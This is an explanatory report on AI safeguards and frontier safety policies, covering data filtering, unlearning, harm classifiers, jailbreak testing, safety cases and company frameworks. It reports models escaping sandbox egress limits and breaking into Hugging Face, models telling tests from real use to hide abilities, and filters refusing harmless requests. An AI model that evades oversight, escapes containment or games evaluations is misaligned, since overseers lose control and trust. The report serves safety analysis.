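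Context also determines how good a safeguard has to be. Safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, while in published tests of AI models, tens of percent of jailbreaks (inputs meant to get a model to do what its developer has forbidden) have succeeded. McDermid and colleagues say this looks a very long way from acceptable but question whether it is, since that depends on how the model is used. For example, a jailbreak that makes a shop's chatbot swear hardly matters.

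A developer that sells a general-purpose model cannot study every use. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it also loses control over who runs the model and with what safeguards. Some release decisions therefore have to rest on upstream tests. Many of these tests concern one broad path to harm, in which someone without expertise gets dangerous technical help from a model and acts on it. A developer can try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, remove it after training, or block the question or the answer.

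### Filtering the training data

Language models learn from enormous collections of text. To filter this data, developers run software that finds and removes documents on a dangerous topic before training starts.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering. They used a keyword list to find documents that might relate to biological threats, then a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to select which of those to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about biological threats, but matched the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

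The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with further training on relevant text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments). Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if the researchers supplied it with the question, as a search tool might.

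For these models, filtering nearly removes the path in which a model supplies the information from memory. The model can still explain information that comes from somewhere else, so a team that connects it to a search engine should record the overall path at most as blocked, not as removed. The models were also small by current standards, and their answers to test questions are only a proxy for the help they could give a real attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the largest models, warns that a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless texts, and that removing everything with a possible harmful use would badly damage models for medicine and science.

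A much larger test came in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

The filter doubled the share of the hacking test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without the filter, the model would have scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor. With it, the model still scored 48 points higher, so filtering removed about a sixth of the increase in hacking ability. The filter neither removes nor blocks the path to harm, because a model that passes four-fifths of a hacking test can still help an attacker a great deal. Moonshot has also published the weights, as Sebastian Raschka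 notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), so it cannot monitor what people do with their own copies.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review that a large group of experts wrote for governments, suggests that filtering works better against complex harmful abilities, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. That can't fully explain why filtering did so much more in the biology experiment, because hacking is complex too. A likelier explanation is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A developer can drop specialist texts on pathogens and still sell a good coding assistant, but not if it drops the texts that teach a model how software works and how it breaks.

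### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to delete knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. In one common form, they train the model further on the dangerous topic but reward it for performing worse on it, while additional training preserves its other knowledge.

This can look like a complete success on a simple test. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied their method to a seven-billion-parameter model, and its score on a set of hazardous biology questions fell from 64% to 31%, where guessing would score 25%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one percentage point.

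That test cannot distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that has merely stopped showing it. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed one that can, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retaught models some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about other facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Models that had lost the knowledge would still have answered poorly, but these recovered 88% of their accuracy from before the unlearning, so most of the information was still in their weights.

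Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. A model may also infer a deleted fact from related facts that remain. The Frontier Model Forum still lists unlearning among exploratory methods.

How much protection unlearning provides depends on who holds the model's weights. If a company keeps them on its own computers and does not let customers retrain the model, unlearning puts a barrier in the path to harm, but its failure rate depends on what customers can do through ordinary questions. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone with modest skill and equipment can take down the barrier and reopen the path. A developer should not record the path as removed in either case, even though the word "unlearning" suggests removal and a test score near chance seems to confirm it.

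### Filters on requests and answers

The third kind of safeguard leaves the knowledge in the model and checks the model's inputs and outputs. A classifier reads the user's request, the model's answer, or both, and scores how likely they are to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. The classifier can be a general language model instructed to detect harm, or a smaller model trained for the job. A probe, which reads the main model's internal calculations instead of its words, takes less computation.

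A stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, as it does for radar operators, so neither rate means much without the other.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with dangerous weapons. They trained the system's classifiers on examples that language models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden content. Of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. With the classifiers, the share of ordinary traffic refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

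On that test the classifiers cut the success rate about twentyfold, which is better than the tenfold reduction that process engineers require of a protection layer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version with much smaller drawbacks. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added about 1% to computing costs. Testers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours of attacks.

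When dangerous requests are rare, even a filter with a low false alarm rate blocks many harmless ones. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a filter that wrongly stops 0.38% of the rest blocks 380 harmless requests for each dangerous one, and at 0.05% it still blocks 50. At the lower rate, automatic blocking inconveniences 50 people for each dangerous request. If the system instead sends the flagged requests to a human reviewer, the reviewer has to spend hours looking for one dangerous request in every 51, and research on rare targets suggests that some will be missed. An automatic filter blocks a path at a rate that testers have measured, while a filter that only flags requests for later review means that the path is watched.

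A filter also may not be independent of the model it guards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the classifier can be another copy of the same model. McDermid and colleagues warn that even two different models are likely to share limitations if they were trained on the same data. An input that misleads one may also mislead the other, just as a stuck sensor can disable both the control and the trip on a pressure vessel. Bengio and colleagues sensibly recommend layers of safeguards because one may succeed where another fails, but developers cannot multiply the failure rates of two layers to estimate how often both fail unless they have tested them together.

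### Failure rates when attackers adapt

A relief valve that fails on one demand in 100 will probably fail about as often next year if someone maintains it. An AI safeguard's failure rate may not stay as stable, because people who attack AI models look for weak points, remember them, and tell others.

In Anthropic's test, about 440 of 10,000 prepared attempts (4.4%) got through the filter. This figure has a narrower meaning than a valve's 1% failure rate, because an attacker who finds an attempt that works can keep using it or post it on a forum. For that attacker, the filter's failure rate is close to 100% until the company repairs the weakness.

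Repeated attempts matter even if nobody learns anything from them. In tests that Bengio and colleagues cite, attackers got round the safeguards of major models about half the time when they had ten tries. If each try had the same, independent chance of success *p*, then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5

which gives a *p* of about 7%. A safeguard that stops 93% of attempts sounds good, but on this assumption it would let through half of all attackers after ten tries and 97% after fifty. Real tries aren't independent. Some attackers will never succeed, and others get better with each attempt.

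The results also depend heavily on who does the testing. Before the automated test, Anthropic had invited outsiders to attack an early version of its classifiers. In an estimated 3,000 hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly every forbidden question. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 the company put an improved version online and challenged the public to break it. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two versions differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but a company that had stopped after the first trial would have overestimated its safeguard.

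In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, using attacks designed for each defence. The reported success rate of attacks against most of these defences had been close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The original figures were presumably accurate for the attacks that the developers had tried.

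Developers can make such tests more informative. The Frontier Model Forum says that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that the estimate errs on the side of caution. It also recommends continuing to measure a safeguard after release, because it can become less effective as attackers learn. A useful record would state how skilled the testers were, how long they worked, what access they had and when they stopped. The next tester can more easily disprove a claim such as "No universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, in this version" than "Robust to jailbreaks", which is much closer to a promise to be careful.

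The model can also adapt to tests. In the next edition of their report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil engineer, relates this to the difference between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. If developers train a model to pass a test for deception, it may deceive less, or it may only get better at passing the test. In the second case, the training has turned an evident failure into a hidden one.

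This problem affects some safeguards more than others. A test of whether a model will behave well depends on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Testers can check whether a filter blocks a given text without relying on that assumption, because they can put the text through the filter without involving the main model.

### Safety cases

A developer may have a dozen test results to consider when deciding whether to release a system. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical technology have used them since.

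Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the safety case to advanced AI. They describe four kinds of argument a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would prevent it from causing one, it could cause one but reliably behaves as intended, or a credible AI adviser judges it to be safe. Data filtering supports the first argument, and filters on answers support the second. McDermid and colleagues have doubts about the first because testers may fail to draw out a dangerous ability that the model has. They have stronger doubts about the AI adviser, which might have the same blind spots as the model it judges.

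The main benefit of a safety case is that it makes people write down what each piece of evidence is supposed to prove and what they have assumed. It adds little evidence of its own. In a short example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer cannot remove all knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from the training data, so it trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that sometimes fails, it also trains the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. Once this is written down, a reviewer can see that the last two safeguards both depend on the model's own training, and can ask whether one jailbreak would defeat them both. Outsiders can also review a published safety argument, and Mylius could look for missing causes of harm only because one was available.

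Feakins and colleagues think that most AI safety cases so far use too little of the safety-case method. These cases concentrate on the moment of release, and their argument is in effect that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. An aircraft engineer argues from decisions made throughout the design, and crash-free tests are only part of the case. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms what the company already wanted to do. They cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence.

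People have died because safety work was done only on paper. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work.

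The most common objection to safety cases for AI is that they cannot cover risks nobody has thought of. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear which hazardous events a developer should list. The Nimrod review does not quite support the objection, because a competent team could have found the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The objection is stronger for new AI models, since a new ability can create a path to harm that no earlier model had.

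However, it applies less to some arguments than to others. A developer may be unable to list every reason why a model might try to reach an outside computer, but doesn't need that list if the model has no working connection, as with the hardware interlocks on the Therac-20. A developer who argues that monitors will recognise each kind of attempt does need the list, or at least a good part of it. Neither safeguard protects against a kind of *harm* that nobody has considered.

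One way to look for what is missing is to have somebody argue the other side. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a red team write a "risk case" against release, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. McDermid, Jia and Habli see considerable merit in this. Feakins, Habli and Morgan are more sceptical, and point out that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. (Ibrahim Habli is an author of both papers.)

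## What AI companies' safety policies commit them to

A safety case is an argument about one system in one use. The largest AI companies also publish general policies, called frontier safety frameworks, on how they will handle severe risks from their most capable models, including models they have yet to build. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI.

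### How an if-then commitment works

Most of these frameworks rely on if-then commitments, in which the company promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic's early policies, for example, required a package of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) if a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. The package included filters against misuse and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic couldn't put it in place, the company was supposed to pause.

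A company can make such a promise years before it knows when the capability will arrive. To hold the company to it, an outsider needs to be able to check whether the model has the capability, whether the safeguards meet the promised standard, and whether the company does what it said it would if they don't. In an invented example, a company promises that if a model triples the rate at which novices complete a set of laboratory tasks, it will not release the model unless jailbreaks succeed in fewer than 1% of test attempts. Someone could measure the novices' completion rate and the jailbreak success rate, and could observe whether the company releases the model.

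The company should also choose that safeguard for that capability on the grounds that it keeps the risk below some limit. British fuel depots use such limits for the risk of fatal accidents.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked for these elements, among many others, in all 12 frameworks. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

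Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

The table shows what they found for the main parts of an if-then commitment.

| Part | Most specific example | The other frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| If: a dangerous capability | OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI: a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Mostly undefined terms such as "meaningful uplift"; 8 of the 12 scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds |
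| Then: security against theft | Google DeepMind cites graded security levels from RAND, a research institute | Only one other company scored above zero for measurable security targets |
| Then: safeguards against misuse | OpenAI describes targets in words, such as resistance to jailbreaks | No company sets a number, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate |
| Otherwise: a pause | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which all scored 50% | The other eight scored 25% or less |

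Even the best pause clauses leave companies a lot of discretion. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise doesn't apply if a competitor's model could do the same. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also had clauses that compared their own risk with what others were doing. Such clauses let companies lower their standards if a competitor does so first.

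Many companies promised to develop safeguards later. These promises, like the Hong Kong hospitals' recommendations for further study, do not protect anyone yet. They were most common for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches", and Anthropic promised to develop a case that its models were safe but gave no plan for it.

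No company showed that its safeguards would meet its own targets. Several promised to test them, and Amazon scored highest, at 50%, because it uses mathematical proofs to verify some of its security measures. No company argued in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit, and none could have, because none had stated what probability of catastrophe it would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not give an acceptable probability for it.

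The frameworks were also weak on dangers that nobody has listed. Nine companies scored zero for looking for new kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%. An early version of OpenAI's framework had a dedicated workstream for this and a warning that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored had neither. The vague wording in these policies shouldn't be mistaken for the general alertness that helps with unforeseen dangers, because a company can be vague about known risks without looking for unknown ones.

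Some of the vagueness reflects immature science. Companies described their security measures much more precisely than their safeguards against misuse (the top scores were 74% for security and 40% for misuse), and security engineers have had decades to agree on standards. But the biggest gap between the median and the best existing practice was in governance, which includes risk officers, audits and board oversight. Banks and nuclear operators developed these practices long ago, so AI companies that omit them can't blame immature science.

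### A precise clause and a vague one

Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security. It specifies the encryption standard for the company's models (AES-256 GCM) and the certification level of the service that holds the keys (FIPS 140-2 Level 3), so an auditor could quickly check whether Amazon meets both. xAI's framework states only that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards". An auditor would first have to decide which standards are appropriate, and xAI could dispute that decision.

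Amazon's clause is specific but not necessarily strong. Encryption protects against a thief who copies a disk, but does little against an employee with permission to use the keys.

xAI did better than Amazon at describing how harm could happen. Its framework sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues considered the best description of its kind in any of the 12. Yet xAI had the lowest score of all, 5%, for what it would do about its risks. Companies that described either the path to harm or the mechanism against it well often neglected the other.

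### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a company that ignores its detailed policy would score higher than one with careful staff and a terse policy. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. The scores also measure whether a company has a process, not how good the process is, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold that it had set far too high.

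The scoring also involves judgement. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% because it looked at a wider range of evidence. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The 54% probably slightly overestimates what one company could achieve. Taking the highest of 12 rough scores on each criterion tends to pick out the generous ones, and some of the best promises come from companies that don't build the most advanced models and may never have to keep those promises.

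Companies also change these policies. In February 2025 xAI published a draft with specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version in August had no such thresholds. The final version also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with "we may notify". An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of one threshold, while the next version defined that threshold only as progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Neither company explained its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or weakening its commitments.

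### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic did give its reasons when it rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. Stelling and colleagues gave their 34% score to the earlier version 2.2, so it does not apply to the current policy. The table lists the main changes, mostly as Williams and Freund describe them.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | An implied promise to pause, with an escape clause if competitors lacked similar safeguards | No promise to pause |
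| Safeguards for future models | Two levels ahead, with the higher levels largely undefined | One level ahead |
| Security against theft by states | A requirement at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one being a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | One threshold, a model that could double the pace of AI progress |
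| ASL-3 safeguards | In force | Still in force, whatever competitors do |
| Internal oversight | A responsible officer, an anonymous reporting channel and a yearly outside check of procedures | The same |
| Risk Reports | None | One every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | A public list of dated, non-binding goals |

Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better, if it can do so at a similar cost. It added a category for sabotage by AI systems inside important organisations, especially AI companies. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with references to hacking, without giving a reason. Five months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was far from the kind of catastrophe the policy addresses, but it suggests that removing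 hacking was an odd decision.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which a company can no longer make a strong case that a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It then supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether they gave real help, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available.

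Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. According to its version log, in April the company stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its board that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, from July, was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic.

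The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more precise in places than version 3.0. One threshold concerns models that could help a well-funded team create a new biological or chemical weapon. It now covers weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19's, whereas in February it covered only those that could do far more. The threshold for automated AI research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

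Some of the safeguards are easier to test than others. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It published how often attacks got past those classifiers, so a tester could run the same attacks on the current filters and compare the results. At the threshold for automated research, its plans include keeping central logs of all critical development work and having AI search them for signs of trouble. The industry-wide recommendations mostly ask a developer to make a "strong argument" that its models will not cause a catastrophe.

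### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. In 2023 he worked with METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He now works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a stake in the company's reputation. But his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is unusually candid about how a fixed safety promise affects the people who have to keep it.

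Karnofsky begins with a success of the old policy, Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse. He thinks they exist in their present form because the policy set a target for them, and that researchers gave the work priority largely for that reason. Making the filters effective then took many departments with other things to do. Engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, others had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who offered the models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. He expects that without a public target, some teams would have cared about this and others wouldn't, and the filters would have been easy to get past.

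He is less sure that it was the best use of so much effort. Strong protection on a few topics might be worth less than moderate protection on many.

The effect on security was more mixed. The old policy's ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how much data can leave its network. These limits are sensible because the weights are very large files that would take a thief a long time to get out. But Karnofsky worries that Anthropic neglected the many small, "unsexy" improvements that would help against all sorts of attack.

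If he is right, specific mitigations have a real drawback, because a team that has to answer for one failure path will spend its time on that path and less on those nobody named. Karnofsky raises this as a worry, without measurements to support it. The security target was also less clear than it looked, so the trouble did not come only from being specific. Some employees thought the target covered theft by skilled colleagues with authorised access to the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't, in which case the company could probably have met it without the new network limits. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders in May 2025, the same month it activated the standard.

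Karnofsky's strongest argument concerns the policy's higher levels. The old policy implied that Anthropic would need to protect its weights against state-backed attackers once its models became capable enough, and its leaders thought models could well reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". So if staff concluded that a model was capable enough to require this protection, they would be forcing their own company to stop, with little visible benefit to anyone. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments, but he didn't want its risk assessments to depend on resisting that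 pressure.

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 fits his description. On 10 February 2026 it announced that the new model did not cross the lower of the two thresholds for AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for new models of that strength. Two weeks later, version 3 of its safety policy removed the threshold.

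Karnofsky concludes that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He suggests that a runner does better by chasing a personal record than the world record. He also thinks Anthropic can be more honest in a Risk Report if it hasn't promised to do something drastic whenever the findings are bad. He accepts that the flexibility to do the right thing also allows a company to do nothing.

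### Broken promises and motivated reasoning

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that the old safety levels were meant to bind Anthropic, so that it would either keep its promises when that became hard or have to admit that it hadn't. He considers the new policy a plan with no real commitments, since Anthropic can change any of it at any time.

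Anthropic can answer, in part, that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and that the escape clause was public. The policy's first version limited that clause to an "extreme emergency", and the second widened it to cover cases where a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. But the clause was in a footnote, while the company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky himself says that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

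He also doubts that any leading company would slow down much on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were short for most of its work, and incidents played a large part in them. His doubt is a good reason to stop making the promise but a poor defence of having made it, because people who relied partly on it when choosing an employer or a position on regulation can't undo those choices.

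Mowshowitz's other main objection is that a developer required to make a "strong argument" for safety will presumably judge for itself whether the argument is strong. He points out that even readers who trust Anthropic to do this may not trust its competitors to. He wants concrete requirements until there is a trustworthy judge. He also regrets the lack of a fixed check before a release, and he worries that a company with no duty to pause will lose the practical ability to do so.

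Karnofsky's own evidence strengthens this objection. If Anthropic's staff felt pressure to find that a model was below a threshold, they will also feel some pressure to find that an argument is strong enough. The pressure may be weaker, because a bad finding no longer means a pause. But it can affect the result more under a softer rule, because an argument is easier to stretch than a number. Mowshowitz cites another critic, who concluded more broadly that if a company can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that would make it pause, the experiment in self-government has failed.

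An outside assessor would address both complaints, since someone who loses nothing when a model crosses a threshold has much less reason to misjudge whether it has. Anthropic largely agrees, and writes in its policy that third parties should probably decide which safety arguments are adequate. However, version 3.0 of the policy required outside review only in narrow cases, and Anthropic explained that few organisations were ready to conduct one.

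### The GovAI verdict

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it as they studied it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather have a company be open about what it won't do than leave a promise in place that it would break. If Anthropic had kept the old policy and then used the escape clause, it would have had a motive to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They considered Risk Reports a real gain because no other leading company explained in a structured way why it went ahead with a model, and because the reports cover some models that the public can't use yet.

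They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic reported that the risk was too high and then justified the release, this would cause much less alarm than breaking a promise to pause. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports. They think Anthropic could have promised more without much difficulty, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability. For now, Anthropic is "grading its own homework". They conclude that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

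### What Anthropic has done under the new policy

By October 2026 Anthropic had met several of its published goals, but what this proves differs a lot from goal to goal. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, and meeting it shows only that work on them has started. The company met it by early April, within six weeks, and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

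Anthropic set itself a more demanding goal for 1 January 2027. It said that its own testers, probably with a lot of automation, would find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October, after it compared an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters that ran from April to September. The goal was never binding, but it had a deadline and a standard that Anthropic could fail to meet, which shows that a company can be specific without making a rigid promise. However, Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

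The first reports also give some support to Karnofsky's prediction about honesty. A headline claim in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that catastrophic harm from a certain kind of hidden misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A company that had promised to keep such risks at an acceptable level might have hesitated to publish that. The report also claims that Anthropic's "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that its list of ways its models could cause harm is good enough. This is as hard to prove in AI as in other fields.

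In November, Anthropic said it had activated part of its safety policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

The dispute continued in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the loss of the pause commitment among his reasons for doubting Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that the change was necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei pointed to costly safety measures the company had taken, including its strict biological filters and its support for a Californian AI safety law. Calvin's complaint was partly about how Anthropic complies with that law.

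### What the laws ask companies to write down

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, but two sets of rules now require them or something similar. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to large developers of the most advanced models. Each must publish a framework that describes how it assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what thresholds it uses, and how it applies safeguards and decides whether they are adequate. The framework must also cover, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights, handles serious incidents, and manages the risks of using models internally. The law lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, but the developer must then follow its framework or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

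The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that satisfies the Code. The Code goes further than the Californian law on what a framework must contain. Companies have to define measurable levels of risk, say which levels they will accept and why, and allow a safety margin.

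OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's official framework in California and the public summary of a longer document in Europe. It covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each of hacking, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for weapons when it gives novices "meaningful" help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This threshold has a precise baseline but still depends on a judgment about what help is "meaningful". For harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, OpenAI has no tiers yet and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

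OpenAI's if-then commitment is fairly detailed about when a model reaches a tier but much less specific about what happens next. OpenAI does not say which safeguards a second-tier model needs or how well they must work. It says only that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and tailors them "as appropriate".

When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it must document why, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. Process engineers similarly ask how a safeguard could degrade. For example, if OpenAI wrote that its case depended on no jailbreak working for more than a few days, a reviewer would know that a longer-lasting jailbreak would overturn it.

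### Whether anyone can enforce a vague promise

How easily a regulator could show that OpenAI had broken its framework varies greatly from clause to clause.

| What OpenAI says it does | What a regulator would need to show a breach |
|---|---|
| Publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Two dates |
| Encrypts unreleased model weights in storage and in transit | An inspection |
| Does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Proof of what level was acceptable |
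| Uses "appropriate" safeguards | Experts who can persuade a court that other safeguards were necessary |
| "May" ask outside experts for advice | Nothing would do, since OpenAI could ask nobody and still comply |

The clauses that matter most for whether a dangerous model gets out are the hardest to enforce, while the easiest are mostly about paperwork and ordinary computer security. Stelling and colleagues add that California law is unclear about what counts as a company violating its own framework. Even a vague promise can have legal consequences, because the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company that called its safeguards appropriate could face legal trouble if it had none, but probably wouldn't if they were only weak.

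Precise wording doesn't guarantee a working safeguard either. OpenAI states in its framework that it runs models in isolated environments "with restricted egress by default", meaning that connections to the outside are limited unless someone allows them. Two months after publication, its models got past such limits during internal tests. The statement may well have been true, and the break-out did not obviously contradict anything else OpenAI had written, because OpenAI had not said how often the limits would fail.

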